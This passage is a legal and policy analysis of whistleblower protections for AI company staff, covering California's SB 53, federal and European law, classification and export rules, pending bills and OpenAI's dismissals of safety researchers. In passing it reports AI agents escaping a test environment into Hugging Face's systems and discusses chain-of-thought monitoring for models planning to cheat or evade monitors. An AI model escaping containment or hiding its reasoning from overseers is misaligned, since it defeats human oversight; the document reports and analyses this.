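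Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical, described earlier, shows how high this threshold is. The model in it can plan cyberattacks that would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage, far below $1 billion. The danger alone wouldn't meet the test unless the attacks could also kill or injure more than 50 people. But the company also misrepresents its test results, which SB 53 now forbids, so an employee could report the false statement even if the danger was too small to meet the test.

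SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to sign a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. The public is not among the recipients the statute lists for these reports, so a company may still forbid its staff to give a newspaper confidential information. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), an article by two whistleblower lawyers, overstates the ban when it says the law prohibits agreements that stop employees speaking publicly.

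Bloomberg Government also criticises SB 53 because, unlike other California whistleblower laws, it doesn't expressly let employees recover money for lost income or emotional distress. A covered employee who reports a breach of law can probably seek damages under section 1102.5, but one who reports only a danger has fewer legal remedies.

Other parts of SB 53 could help before anyone retaliates. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), employers must tell staff about their rights and have them acknowledge a written notice every year. They must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to any employee who reports a concern, and summarise reports for officers and directors every quarter. Covered employees' reports to the state are exempt from California's public-records law,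 so newspapers and competitors can't use that law to obtain them.

### Talking to colleagues

Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together to improve their working conditions, even if they have no union. So AI engineers may compare pay, complain together about exhausting release schedules and, in some cases, take those complaints to the press. In 2023 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, ruled in *McLaren Macomb* that an employer broke the law by offering laid-off workers severance agreements with broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms.

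But a danger to the public isn't usually a working condition. In a 2004 case, *Waters of Orchard Park*, two nurses called a state hotline because a nursing home was too hot for its patients. The board found that section 7 didn't protect the call, because the nurses were acting for the patients rather than for themselves and their colleagues. By the same reasoning, section 7 may not protect engineers who jointly warn that a model could help terrorists. They have a better case if they complain that managers make them approve models without enough time to test them, because that complaint concerns their own work.

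Section 7 also excludes supervisors. A senior researcher who can hire, discipline or assign work to others may be excluded, even though she probably knows more than the people she supervises.

### One skipped test and four recipients

Suppose a large AI company in San Francisco has promised, in a published framework, to run a particular cyberattack test before every release. Managers skip the test, release the model and announce that they followed the framework. An engineer who works on training software, and is not on the safety team, finds out.

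She first writes to California's attorney general. The skipped test and the false announcement both appear to breach SB 53, so section 1102.5 protects her, although she isn't a covered employee under SB 53 itself. She describes the missing test without revealing how the model works, so her letter contains no trade secrets. If the framework had never mentioned this test, and the company had made no false statement about it, she might have no legal violation to report, and the company could then fire her for the same letter.

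Next she writes to the SEC. If the company told investors that it ran the test, she is reporting a possible securities violation. Rule 21F-17 then stops the company from using her confidentiality agreement against her, and Dodd-Frank protects her job. If the company told investors nothing about the test, those laws may not apply. But section 1102.5 should still protect her, because she is reporting a breach of California law to a government agency.

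If she then tells an outside evaluator, the company can probably fire her, because no statute in the table names evaluators as recipients. If it sued her for breach of contract, she could rely on the reasoning in the oil-well case, but winning wouldn't get her job back. She would be safer at a company that has told its staff to talk to the evaluator, as Anthropic has done with METR, because she would have permission. Sarbanes-Oxley also protects reports to people "working for the employer" who have authority to investigate misconduct. She could argue that this covers an evaluator working inside the company, though METR's independence would count against her.

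Finally she gives the story to a journalist. Under *Tides*, Sarbanes-Oxley doesn't protect leaks to the press, and neither does section 1102.5. The leak may also weaken the protection she already had for her letter to the attorney general. Under California law, once she shows that the letter contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. That would have been hard to prove before the leak, but now the company can point to a rule against media leaks and to other people it fired for breaking it.

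If she gave the newspaper only her opinion, she wouldn't breach her confidentiality agreement, but the company could still dismiss her unless some other law applied.

### Should the law protect disclosures to safety groups?

Bullock, whom Nolan quotes on the OpenAI dismissals, wrote that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside AI safety organisations, and that in his opinion such disclosures probably shouldn't be protected. He added that this didn't make the dismissals right or acceptable.

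The best argument for his view is that a private group may have neither the power to fix a problem nor a legal duty to keep the information secret. Anyone can found a safety group, including someone who works for a competitor. If the law protected disclosures to all such groups, a company would have little control over where its secrets went. Wilson and colleagues, who want stronger protection for AI employees, would also let them share trade secrets only with official oversight bodies.

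One reply is that the official who receives a report may not understand it. Wilson and colleagues themselves mention that government agencies are short of qualified technical staff. An attorney general's office might need weeks to find someone who can judge whether a skipped test matters, while an evaluator who tests models every day might know within an hour. The Right to Warn signatories wanted employees to be able to report to a suitable independent organisation as well as to regulators. Nolan notes that the AI industry has slowly begun to invite such groups in, which makes it harder to argue that companies can never trust them with sensitive information.

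A law could address both sides' concerns by naming the evaluators who may receive reports and binding them to secrecy. The engineer could then report the skipped test to an expert, but only one named in the law. An evaluator that depends on the companies for access might be reluctant to act on her report, so she would still need the right to go to the government.

### Europe and the UK

European law goes further than American law because it can protect someone who discloses information publicly. The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants who report breaches of many EU laws. Since 2 August 2026 it has also applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, so skipping an evaluation could be a breach. The directive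 also covers conduct that is technically legal but defeats the purpose of the rules.

An employee may report inside the company or go straight to a public authority. She may go to the press if the authority doesn't take appropriate action within the time allowed, normally three months. She may go to the press straight away if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the danger to the public is imminent or manifest, or that going to the authority would be risky for her or unlikely to work.

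An employee who meets these conditions isn't liable for breaking her confidentiality agreement if she reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal the company's breach. The same applies to disclosing trade secrets. She can tell a newspaper that the company skipped a test, but she would struggle to show that she also needed to hand over the model's source code. In retaliation cases, the employer has to prove that it had other reasons for its decision.

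If the engineer from the example worked in Dublin, she could write to the authority, wait three months and then go to a journalist if nothing happened. In San Francisco, her employer could fire her for talking to the journalist, no matter how long she had waited.

Under the UK's Employment Rights Act 1996, as amended in 1998, a worker may disclose information that she reasonably believes shows a danger to anyone's health or safety, even if no one has broken an AI regulation. She must also reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest. The act voids any contract term insofar as it would prevent a protected disclosure. A worker who loses her job for making one can claim compensation with no upper limit.

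An employee can most easily claim protection if she tells her employer or a regulator on an official list of "prescribed persons". She may go to others, including an evaluator or a journalist, if she acts reasonably, isn't seeking personal gain and reasonably believes the information is substantially true. She usually also needs to have told her employer or a regulator first, or to have good reason to fear retaliation or the loss of evidence. This last requirement doesn't apply if the problem is exceptionally serious.

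These conditions partly answer Bullock's concern, because they protect warnings to private recipients without protecting every leak. But an engineer in London has to judge, perhaps without a lawyer, whether a court will later find that she acted reasonably. A list of recipients is narrower but easier to follow.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Six US senators, three from each party, introduced a federal bill in May 2025. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would cover current and former employees and contractors of any employer, not only the largest AI developers. It would protect them when they reasonably believe they are reporting one of the following:

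- a breach of federal law connected with AI
- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security
- a security weakness that could let someone, including a foreign entity, acquire an advanced AI system

Under the bill, employees could report to a regulator, law enforcement, Congress, a manager or a colleague with authority to act. The bill leaves out the press and safety groups, so it wouldn't protect the engineer's last two disclosures. It also requires the employee's act to be lawful.

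The federal bill would also protect reports of dangers that aren't catastrophic. Sayidali and colleagues cite an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They argue that if an employee had foreseen this and reported it to the government, it is unclear whether current law would have protected her. SB 53 would have done so only if she expected more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The federal bill would require her only to believe that the danger was substantial and specific, and that the company wasn't responding appropriately.

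The third category is relevant to the China argument because it would protect employees who speak up out of fear of foreign theft. For example, an employee who thinks that too many people can copy the model weights could report it under the bill even if the company has broken no law.

The bill could leave some employees unprotected when they need to reveal trade secrets. The immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act covers only reports of a suspected breach of law, while the bill also covers reports of dangers that involve no breach. Suppose an engineer reveals a training method to a congressional committee to explain such a danger. The company could argue that the bill doesn't protect her because her disclosure broke trade-secret law and so wasn't lawful. Congress could avoid this dispute by extending the immunity to every report the bill protects.

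An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department and could go to federal court if the department hadn't decided within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay and compensation for other losses, including her legal costs. For example, if she earned $300,000 a year and was out of work for 18 months, her lost pay would be $450,000, so the company would owe her $900,000 plus interest.

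The right to go to court matters because the department can be slow. The bill borrows the department's procedure for aviation workers. Wilson and colleagues report that investigators took nearly four years to investigate a complaint by John Barnett, a Boeing whistleblower. Another three years passed before Boeing's lawyers questioned him under oath, and he died before they finished.

*Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups wrote in support of the bill to the chair of the Senate committee responsible for it. In June 2026 Grassley, the AI bill's lead sponsor, and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

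In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). This procedure skips the usual debate and vote, but a single senator can stop it by objecting. KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) reports that senators of both parties blocked several unrelated bills this way before leaving to campaign. Senator John Kennedy, who was seeking unanimous consent for his own AI bill, told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that passing an AI bill before the November elections "would be impossible".

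Grassley's bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500. Lawmakers were still negotiating the defence bill at the start of December, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push to add chip export restrictions to that bill. If neither bill becomes law with these protections before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to start again in the next Congress, when Democrats will control both chambers.

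Congress could also weaken employees' existing protection. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill on the safety of advanced models, would replace frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to the office of one of the bill's authors (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If the bill displaced SB 53's duties, skipping a test would no longer break California law. Section 1102.5 would then protect an engineer who reported the skipped test only if the federal rules required the test. A newer draft would displace only state laws that are less strict than the federal rules, according to Lau and colleagues.

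The main objection to Grassley's bill is that employees can sue only after they have spoken up and their employer has retaliated, so the bill does not help those who stay silent. Bullock and Arnold expect it to help earlier, because a ban on retaliation encourages people to come forward and signals that the government values whistleblowing. They also praise the clause that prevents any contract from removing an employee's rights. This would settle whether a confidentiality agreement can block a protected report, but only for employees who know about the clause.

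A legal remedy may not be enough to make the hypothetical employee from earlier speak up. She holds $2 million in equity, wrongly believes she has a 30% chance of losing it if she speaks, and would give up at most $100,000 to get her warning out. If she learned of the new law and expected a court to restore 80% of whatever she lost, $400,000 would still be at risk. Her expected loss would be 0.30 × $400,000, or $120,000, so she would stay silent. Learning the true odds would be enough to make her speak, even without the new law.

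Telling employees what they may safely report could do more than raising the damages they might win years later. Wilson and colleagues want the law to require companies to inform staff of their whistleblower rights, and to forbid policies that stop them from reporting serious risks to the government. Grassley's bill would do neither. Under it, a company could keep a misleading clause in its contracts without paying a fine, as long as it never retaliated against anyone who ignored the clause.

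## Classified work, export controls and defence contracts

An engineer could go to prison for describing her employer's technology if officials had classified the information, if export law restricted it, or if she took trade secrets with a criminal purpose. If her employer calls the technology a matter of national security, she may think she could go to prison even when none of these conditions applies, but the company's reason for secrecy then has no more legal force than a commercial one.

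### What the government can classify

Under Executive Order 13526 (2009), officials can classify information only if the US government owns or controls it, or if it was produced by or for the government. They must also expect its disclosure to damage national security. They may not classify information to hide a violation of law or prevent embarrassment. A model that a company trains with its own money for its own customers doesn't normally meet the first condition, however dangerous it is.

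The government can restrict some information even when it comes from a private individual. It treats nuclear weapon designs as restricted from the moment anyone produces them, so a tester who gets a model to write one could hold restricted information without a security clearance. The government can also order an inventor to keep a private invention secret after she applies for a patent.

Military work gives AI companies' staff more classified information. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four frontier AI companies in 2025. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. Staff on such projects may learn what the military uses a model for and how well the model works.

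The same weakness in a model can be classified in one setting and not in another. Suppose a model sometimes misreads map coordinates. An engineer who finds this while testing the commercial version has learned a private company's secret. If she instead learns it from a report on a classified military exercise, she can't repeat what the report contains.

Some government information is restricted without being classified. A standard clause in Pentagon contracts bars companies from releasing even unclassified information about the contract without approval. Most of the information a frontier AI company holds is probably still private and unclassified, because its main models are commercial products. But nobody has published a count, and that share will shrink if companies do more of their work for the military.

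### What a cleared employee signs

An employee who receives a security clearance signs Standard Form 312, an agreement with the US government rather than with her employer. She promises not to give classified information to anyone without authorisation, even after she leaves the job. If she isn't sure whether something is classified, she must ask an authorised official before disclosing it.

Some employees must also submit their writing for prepublication review, in which officials check a text for secrets before anyone else sees it. Form 4414, the agreement for people with access to especially sensitive intelligence, requires this for any text that might contain or describe such intelligence, including fiction. The agency may take up to 30 working days (six weeks) to reply, which would be too long for an engineer who wants to warn about a model due for release within a week.

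In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's agreement to let the agency review his writing before publication. Frank Snepp had published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it. The government didn't claim in the case that the book contained classified information, but the court still made him hand over what he earned from it because he had broken the agreement. It reasoned that an author may not know which details would help an enemy.

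*Snepp* doesn't apply to an engineer who has never signed an agreement with the government. Her employer might sue her over a blog post, but no agency has a right to review it before she publishes it.

An employee who leaks classified information also risks prison. Under the Espionage Act, wilfully giving national defence information to someone not entitled to it carries up to ten years. Prosecutors don't have to show that the leaker wanted to help an enemy, and courts have not accepted a wish to inform the public as a defence. Reality Winner, who leaked the report on Russian cyberattacks, pleaded guilty and was sentenced to five years and three months.

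A contractor's employee who learns of a serious problem in classified intelligence work can lawfully take it to an inspector general. Under the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998, the inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint seems credible. If it does, the agency head has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees in Congress. If the inspector general doesn't find it credible, the employee may contact the committees directly, but must first give notice and follow directions for doing so securely.

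FAS's *Bill to Strengthen Whistleblower Protections Advances*, an older post about a proposed reform, called the act's provisions "comparatively flimsy". Congress has since forbidden retaliation against intelligence contractors' employees who make such reports, but it left enforcement to the president, so an employee who loses her job can't sue under that law. She may also have to wait for the security directions. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* describes a proposal that would require inspectors general to provide them within seven days.

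### Talking to foreign colleagues and evaluators

Under the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department enforces, telling a foreign national inside the United States about controlled technology counts as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". The rule covers conversations and source code as well as documents, but it doesn't apply to colleagues who are permanent US residents. Wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison.

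The rule covers only "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use a product, and sharing it often requires no licence. An engineer who tells a Chinese colleague that managers skipped a safety test isn't sharing technology, because the colleague can't use that fact to build anything. Explaining the training code may count as an export, but she needs a licence only if the regulations restrict that kind of technology for that country. Employees who design advanced chips are more likely to work with restricted technology than those who train language models.

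In January 2025 the US Commerce Department published a rule that would have required licences to export the unpublished weights of the most capable AI models, those trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. That left commercial weights subject only to general export restrictions, such as those on embargoed countries, blacklisted buyers and weapons uses.

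These rules can change quickly. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026), the documents sent to Congress by 30 November 2026 included an interim Commerce rule on remote access to advanced semiconductors. The rule's title refers to chips rather than model weights.

The State Department enforces stricter rules for military technology, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. They restrict "technical data", meaning information needed to design, build or operate military equipment. An engineer who adapts a model to guide a missile would probably need authorisation before explaining the work to a British colleague, but she could tell the same colleague about a test of the company's public chatbot.

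An outside evaluator's nationality and location therefore matter only if the engineer shares restricted technical details. Emailing a file with those details to an evaluator in London is an export, and showing it to a British evaluator in San Francisco is a deemed export. Telling either evaluator that the company cut its testing from six weeks to one isn't an export, though it may breach her confidentiality agreement. A report to an American official in the United States isn't an export either, whatever it contains.

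Export rules can allow warnings. The Commerce Department restricts exports of technology for building hacking tools but exempts vulnerability disclosure, in which someone reports a software flaw to the people responsible for fixing it. The exemption depends on who receives the information and why, so a researcher can warn a foreign software company without applying for a licence.

An engineer may not know which export-control list covers her work, and the penalties for a violation are frightening. A manager who says "that could be an export violation" may silence her even when no licence is needed. Ordinary commercial secrecy can't produce this fear, so it is one way the national-security framing could further deter employees from speaking up. Companies could reduce the fear by telling staff which projects involve restricted technology.

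### The intent that makes someone a spy

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two crimes that require different intent. Economic espionage, under section 1831, is stealing a trade secret while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government or someone acting for one. It carries up to 15 years in prison. Ordinary trade secret theft, under section 1832, is stealing a secret with the intent to use it for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, while intending or knowing that the theft will injure the owner. It carries up to ten years.

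An engineer who tells a newspaper that her company skipped a test would be hard to convict of economic espionage or trade-secret theft. The skipped test is probably not a trade secret, and although she knows the story will hurt the company, she isn't trying to help a foreign government or make money for anyone.

She would be in more danger if she posted a secret training method online to prove how easily someone could misuse it. A prosecutor might argue that she knew Chinese state laboratories would read it. But the judge found too little evidence of intent even against Ding, who had sought business in China, so an engineer with no dealings with a foreign government would have a stronger defence. If she instead gave the method to an official in confidence to report a suspected crime, the trade-secret immunity described earlier would protect her.

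The crime therefore depends on intent, but a company's leak policy usually applies regardless of intent. Selling a secret to a competitor and giving one to a safety group can both be unauthorised disclosures, and the company may dismiss people for either.

### How a government contract can protect employees

An AI company that works for the government takes on duties to its own staff as well as more secrets. Two statutes forbid it to punish employees for certain reports. Section 4701 of title 10 of the US Code covers contractors to the Pentagon and NASA, and section 4712 of title 41 covers contractors to most civilian agencies. According to the National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors* (2026), they protect an employee who reasonably believes that she is reporting evidence of:

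- gross mismanagement of a federal contract or grant
- gross waste of federal money
- abuse of authority relating to a contract or grant
- a breach of law related to a contract or grant
- a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety

The last item could matter most to AI employees, because a report under it needs to involve neither a broken law nor a danger as large as SB 53 requires. If an engineer at a Pentagon contractor found that a new model would help almost anyone attack a hospital's computers, she could report it to any of the official recipients listed earlier, such as a member of Congress or an inspector general.

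The statutes don't explicitly require the danger to come from the government work, so they may cover dangers from a purely commercial model. A court might disagree. Representative Eric Burlison, speaking in support of a bill to amend the statutes, described the danger as one "related to a contract or grant", according to the Congressional Record (2026).

An employee who suffers retaliation has three years to complain to the agency's inspector general and may later sue in federal court, where she can ask for a jury. She can recover her job, lost pay and legal fees.

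She might first have to prove that the statute covers her. In June 2025 the Pentagon announced OpenAI's $200 million award as an "other transaction agreement" with a subsidiary, OpenAI Public Sector LLC. Such agreements are not ordinary contracts in law, and the Pentagon uses them to buy prototypes without following its usual contracting rules. OpenAI could argue that the agreement doesn't make it a contractor, or that an engineer employed by another part of the company doesn't work for the contractor. A separate, ordinary federal contract could settle whether OpenAI is a contractor.

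The statutes also don't protect a report that relates to an intelligence agency's activities, or one based on something an employee discovered while doing work for such an agency. An employee who is installing a model at the National Security Agency and learns that it fabricates evidence has to rely on the weaker intelligence rules, although section 4701 might have protected her if she had found the same fault in the company's own laboratory.

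FAR 52.203-19, a clause in most federal contracts, forbids contractors to require confidentiality agreements that stop employees from lawfully reporting waste, fraud or abuse to a federal investigator, such as an inspector general. Contractors must also tell current staff that any existing terms of this kind no longer apply. The clause doesn't override the government's own agreements on classified information.

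The clause covers less than the statutes do. Unlike them, it doesn't mention Congress. It also doesn't mention dangers that involve no waste, fraud or abuse, and the contracting rules it belongs to don't automatically apply to other transaction agreements. But if a company under an ordinary contract billed the Pentagon for a safety test it never ran, that would look like fraud, so the company could not use a confidentiality agreement to stop an engineer from telling an inspector general.

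The False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government, would help her too. The Employment Law Group's *Win More Whistleblower Retaliation Cases* (2026) explains that since 2009 the act has protected employees who report suspected fraud to a supervisor or refuse to take part in it. In *Huang v. UVA*, the judge told the jury that the employee didn't need to know the act existed. The jury awarded him more than $819,000.

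### A new order on talking to Congress

On 20 November 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14438. It requires contractors to tell the White House "immediately" about congressional requests concerning their work or communications with the executive branch. They must also follow instructions to withhold communications that the White House or an agency considers privileged. A company that disobeys could lose its contracts.

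The order doesn't mention employees and can't override the two statutes. But the National Law Review notes that it is unclear whether a message from a committee's staff to one employee counts as a congressional request. A cautious company might tell employees to send every such message to the legal department. An engineer who wants to report a danger confidentially would then have to choose between following that instruction and using a right she may not know she has.

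The statutes also contain a narrow exception that lets a company punish an employee if an official with the legal authority to order the punishment does so. No court has decided whether an instruction under the new order could qualify.

### The contractors bill

The Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026 would close that exception. The Senate passed its version, S. 4631, without objection on 21 May (text at congress.wiki, 2026), and the House passed a similar bill, H.R. 5578, on 20 July. The two versions differ mainly on intelligence work.

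| | Law now | House version, July | Senate version, May |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Refusing an order to break the law** | Not mentioned | Protected | Protected |
| **Former employees** | Not mentioned | Protected if they reported before they left | Protected if they reported before they left |
| **An official asks for a reprisal** | Allowed if the order is mandatory and within the official's authority | Never allowed | Never allowed |
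| **Agreements that waive employees' rights** | Void | Void, including agreements to use private arbitration | Void, including agreements to use private arbitration |
| **Intelligence contractors' staff** | Excluded | Excluded | Covered |

The Senate's version would give the engineer at the National Security Agency the right to go to court, but she would still have to keep classified details from anyone not entitled to them. Neither version mentions other transaction agreements, so OpenAI's staff could still face a dispute over whether their employer is a contractor.

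Representative Suhas Subramanyam said that contractors are less likely to report wrongdoing because they fear retaliation. Burlison told the House that the federal housing department's inspector general had found that weak protection discouraged contractors from coming forward. If the sponsors are right, fear as well as secrecy keeps employees silent, since much of what a housing contractor knows isn't secret. In FedManager's *Congress Approves Expanded Whistleblower Protections for Federal Contractors*, Robert Garcia, the House committee's senior Democrat, said that the bill would close loopholes that leave whistleblowers exposed.

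That headline was premature, because both chambers must pass the same text. Newsroom America's *House Returns Week of November 30 With Whistleblower, Transplant and Affordability Bills* (2026) listed the Senate's bill for debate in the House "as amended". The House debated it on 30 November, and the presiding officer declared it passed on a voice vote. Representative Glenn Grothman, who had moved the bill, then objected that too few members were present, which postponed the vote. This is a common way to obtain a recorded vote and doesn't mean he opposed the bill. If the House passes the amended version, the Senate will have to accept the changes before the current Congress ends.

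### The insider-threat bill

Congress is also considering measures that would make AI companies watch their staff more closely. The National Defense Authorization Act for 2026 already directs the Pentagon to develop a security framework for AI that covers insider threats, according to Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025). On 29 September, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced S. 5601, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026. The bill was still before the Senate Armed Services Committee in October.

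The bill would cover companies with Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total, or that are seeking such contracts, if they have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years or use a model from a company that has. The Vanguard USA reports that they would have to:

- describe how they vet staff, control access and prevent the theft of model weights
- report known or suspected espionage, theft, sabotage and other serious security incidents
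- confirm this information at least every 90 days
- notify the Pentagon within 72 hours of anything that poses an acute national-security risk

Banks says that adversaries are trying to steal the technology and exploit any weakness, and that the Pentagon needs to see insider threats in order to stop them. On 7 October he wrote to the defence secretary and the White House budget director, warning that a malicious employee could steal weights or put a hidden flaw in a military system. IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models* reports that he cited Ding's conviction for economic espionage, which the judge had thrown out seven weeks earlier. Banks didn't identify any new spying at the companies that work with the Pentagon.

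Gillibrand has wider concerns about the Pentagon's use of AI, and in June she introduced a bill to regulate its use for domestic surveillance, nuclear weapons and autonomous weapons. Nextgov's *Tech bills of the week* (2026) quotes her warning that the Pentagon was moving towards deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails in place". The notification system in S. 5601 grew out of that bill.

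The Vanguard USA describes provisions of S. 5601 that place duties on companies and the Pentagon, but none that protect employees who report problems. The House Rules Committee's related *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) proposed voluntary guidance on vetting, monitoring and spotting unusual behaviour among staff, and it also contained no protection for people who report problems.

S. 5601 could still help some employees indirectly. Under the bill, a company that hid the theft of its model weights would break a rule related to its contract, so section 4701 could protect an engineer who told an inspector general. At present, she might have to argue that the theft endangers public safety to be protected.

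But the bill could also make employees more afraid to speak up. A company that must keep satisfying the Pentagon about its insider-threat measures has a reason to monitor more messages and investigate more contacts. It might also report an employee who copied test results for a regulator as a suspected insider threat. Fox's *Sen Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs* describes a similar measure that Banks worked on for the annual defence bill, and notes his concern about Chinese nationals at American AI companies. Those employees would have the most reason to fear being reported. Congress could reduce this risk by stating in the bill that a protected disclosure is not an insider-threat incident.

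## Employees dismissed over disclosure, 2024 and 2026

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024, and Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang around 1 October 2026. These are the two best-documented cases of AI safety staff being dismissed over alleged disclosures. Both disputes involved contact with outside safety researchers. American whistleblower law doesn't name such researchers as recipients of disclosures, so what staff could tell them depended largely on OpenAI's own rules.

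### Leopold Aschenbrenner, April 2024

Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems more capable than themselves. In 2023 he wrote an internal memo warning that the company was not protecting its model weights and algorithmic secrets well enough against spies, especially those of the Chinese Communist Party. After a major security incident, he shared the memo with the board. Aschenbrenner says, in thezvi's summary, that the human resources department then gave him an official warning for going to the board and told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive.

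thezvi thinks it absurd to call the memo either of those things. Someone in human resources might reasonably worry about a document that cast suspicion on Chinese colleagues, but whether this one did depends on its wording, which isn't public.

OpenAI's leak allegation concerned a different document, which Aschenbrenner had sent to three outside researchers for comments. In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described it as a set of ideas about the safety and security measures needed on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. He said that OpenAI's safety staff often sought outside comments like this at the time, and that he had removed what he thought was sensitive before sharing it. When he asked what was confidential in it, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027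 or 2028. He thought this was already public, because OpenAI had announced in July 2023 that his team aimed to solve its central problem within four years.

Before dismissing Aschenbrenner, OpenAI questioned him about his views on safety, his team's loyalty to the company and his actions during the crisis of November 2023, when the board removed Sam Altman and then took him back. About 95% of the staff had signed a letter demanding Altman's return, but Aschenbrenner apparently had not, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. He told Patel that OpenAI also accused him of being unhelpful during the investigation, because at first he couldn't remember who had received the document. He says the company told him explicitly that the security memo was the reason it was firing him rather than warning him again.

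The dismissal became public that April, when The Information reported that OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted that it was unclear what either man had supposedly leaked. Aschenbrenner later gave his account, but Izmailov's case remains unclear.

An OpenAI spokeswoman said in The New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns Aschenbrenner raised had not led to his departure, and that the company disagreed with many of his later claims, including his description of its security. She added that OpenAI had dealt with the 2023 intrusion into its staff forum, and had told the board about it, before he joined. By his account, the incident that led him to go to the board happened after he had written his memo as an employee, so the two sides may have meant different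 incidents.

The two accounts lead to different conclusions about OpenAI. If the company fired him only for the planning document, it enforced its confidentiality rule over a date that probably wasn't a technical secret and that he had shared with three researchers rather than the press. If the memo was the deciding factor, the company punished him for telling its own board about a danger, and he had done so without the protection later requested in the Right to Warn letter.

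Aschenbrenner wanted OpenAI to guard its secrets more tightly for national-security reasons, and he named China as the concern. By his account, this concern led him to speak up, and OpenAI rejected his argument. His case is therefore evidence that a frontier AI company may punish an employee over disclosure without invoking national security.

### The design that OpenAI wanted to protect

The 2026 dismissals grew out of a dispute about a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Safety researchers want this reasoning to be readable because it can reveal that a model is planning to cheat or evade its monitors, even when its final answer looks harmless. If the model does more of its reasoning in internal numbers that nobody can read, researchers lose one of their best ways to catch such plans and to find out afterwards why the model misbehaved.

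All three researchers had worked on this problem. Korbak and Balesni led a 2025 paper on monitoring chains of thought, and Wang co-wrote it. At OpenAI, Korbak helped investigate why readability had dropped in models in the class of GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship. Balesni tested whether models pursued goals of their own. Wang helped run the programme that prepared safety cases, structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use.

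In the summer of 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid less readable designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal OpenAI channel with about two dozen members, including the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive and, with OpenAI's permission, shared an edited version with Greenblatt.

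Greenblatt soon had a second reason to talk to OpenAI staff. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company let METR investigate, and METR hired him to help read the agents' logs. The Wall Street Journal reports that people inside OpenAI disagreed over the scope of METR's work. Mia Glaese, a vice president, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak argued that METR would get too little access. OpenAI nevertheless made Korbak METR's technical point of contact. He says he wrote to Greenblatt on OpenAI's internal messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

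On 1 September, The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but left less of its thinking visible. Pachocki called the report "confused", but he also said publicly that he worried companies might race to build models nobody could monitor.

A leak of this kind could harm safety as well as OpenAI's business, because a competitor who hears that a less readable design makes a model more capable has a reason to try it. Korbak, Balesni and Wang later said in their defence that the article had undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits, and that they therefore had no reason to leak the story.

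OpenAI soon published the main safety fact itself when it released Astra in early September. Its documentation acknowledged that the model was harder to monitor, as Koch (2026) notes in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*. In written questions dated 9 September, Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI how "opaque recurrence" and "recurrent depth" would affect oversight of its agents. Recurrent depth means passing a model's internal numbers through the same layers several times, so that it does more computation before writing each word. By then, OpenAI still had to protect only how the technique worked, if The Information had described it correctly at all.

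### Unlocked phones and simultaneous meetings

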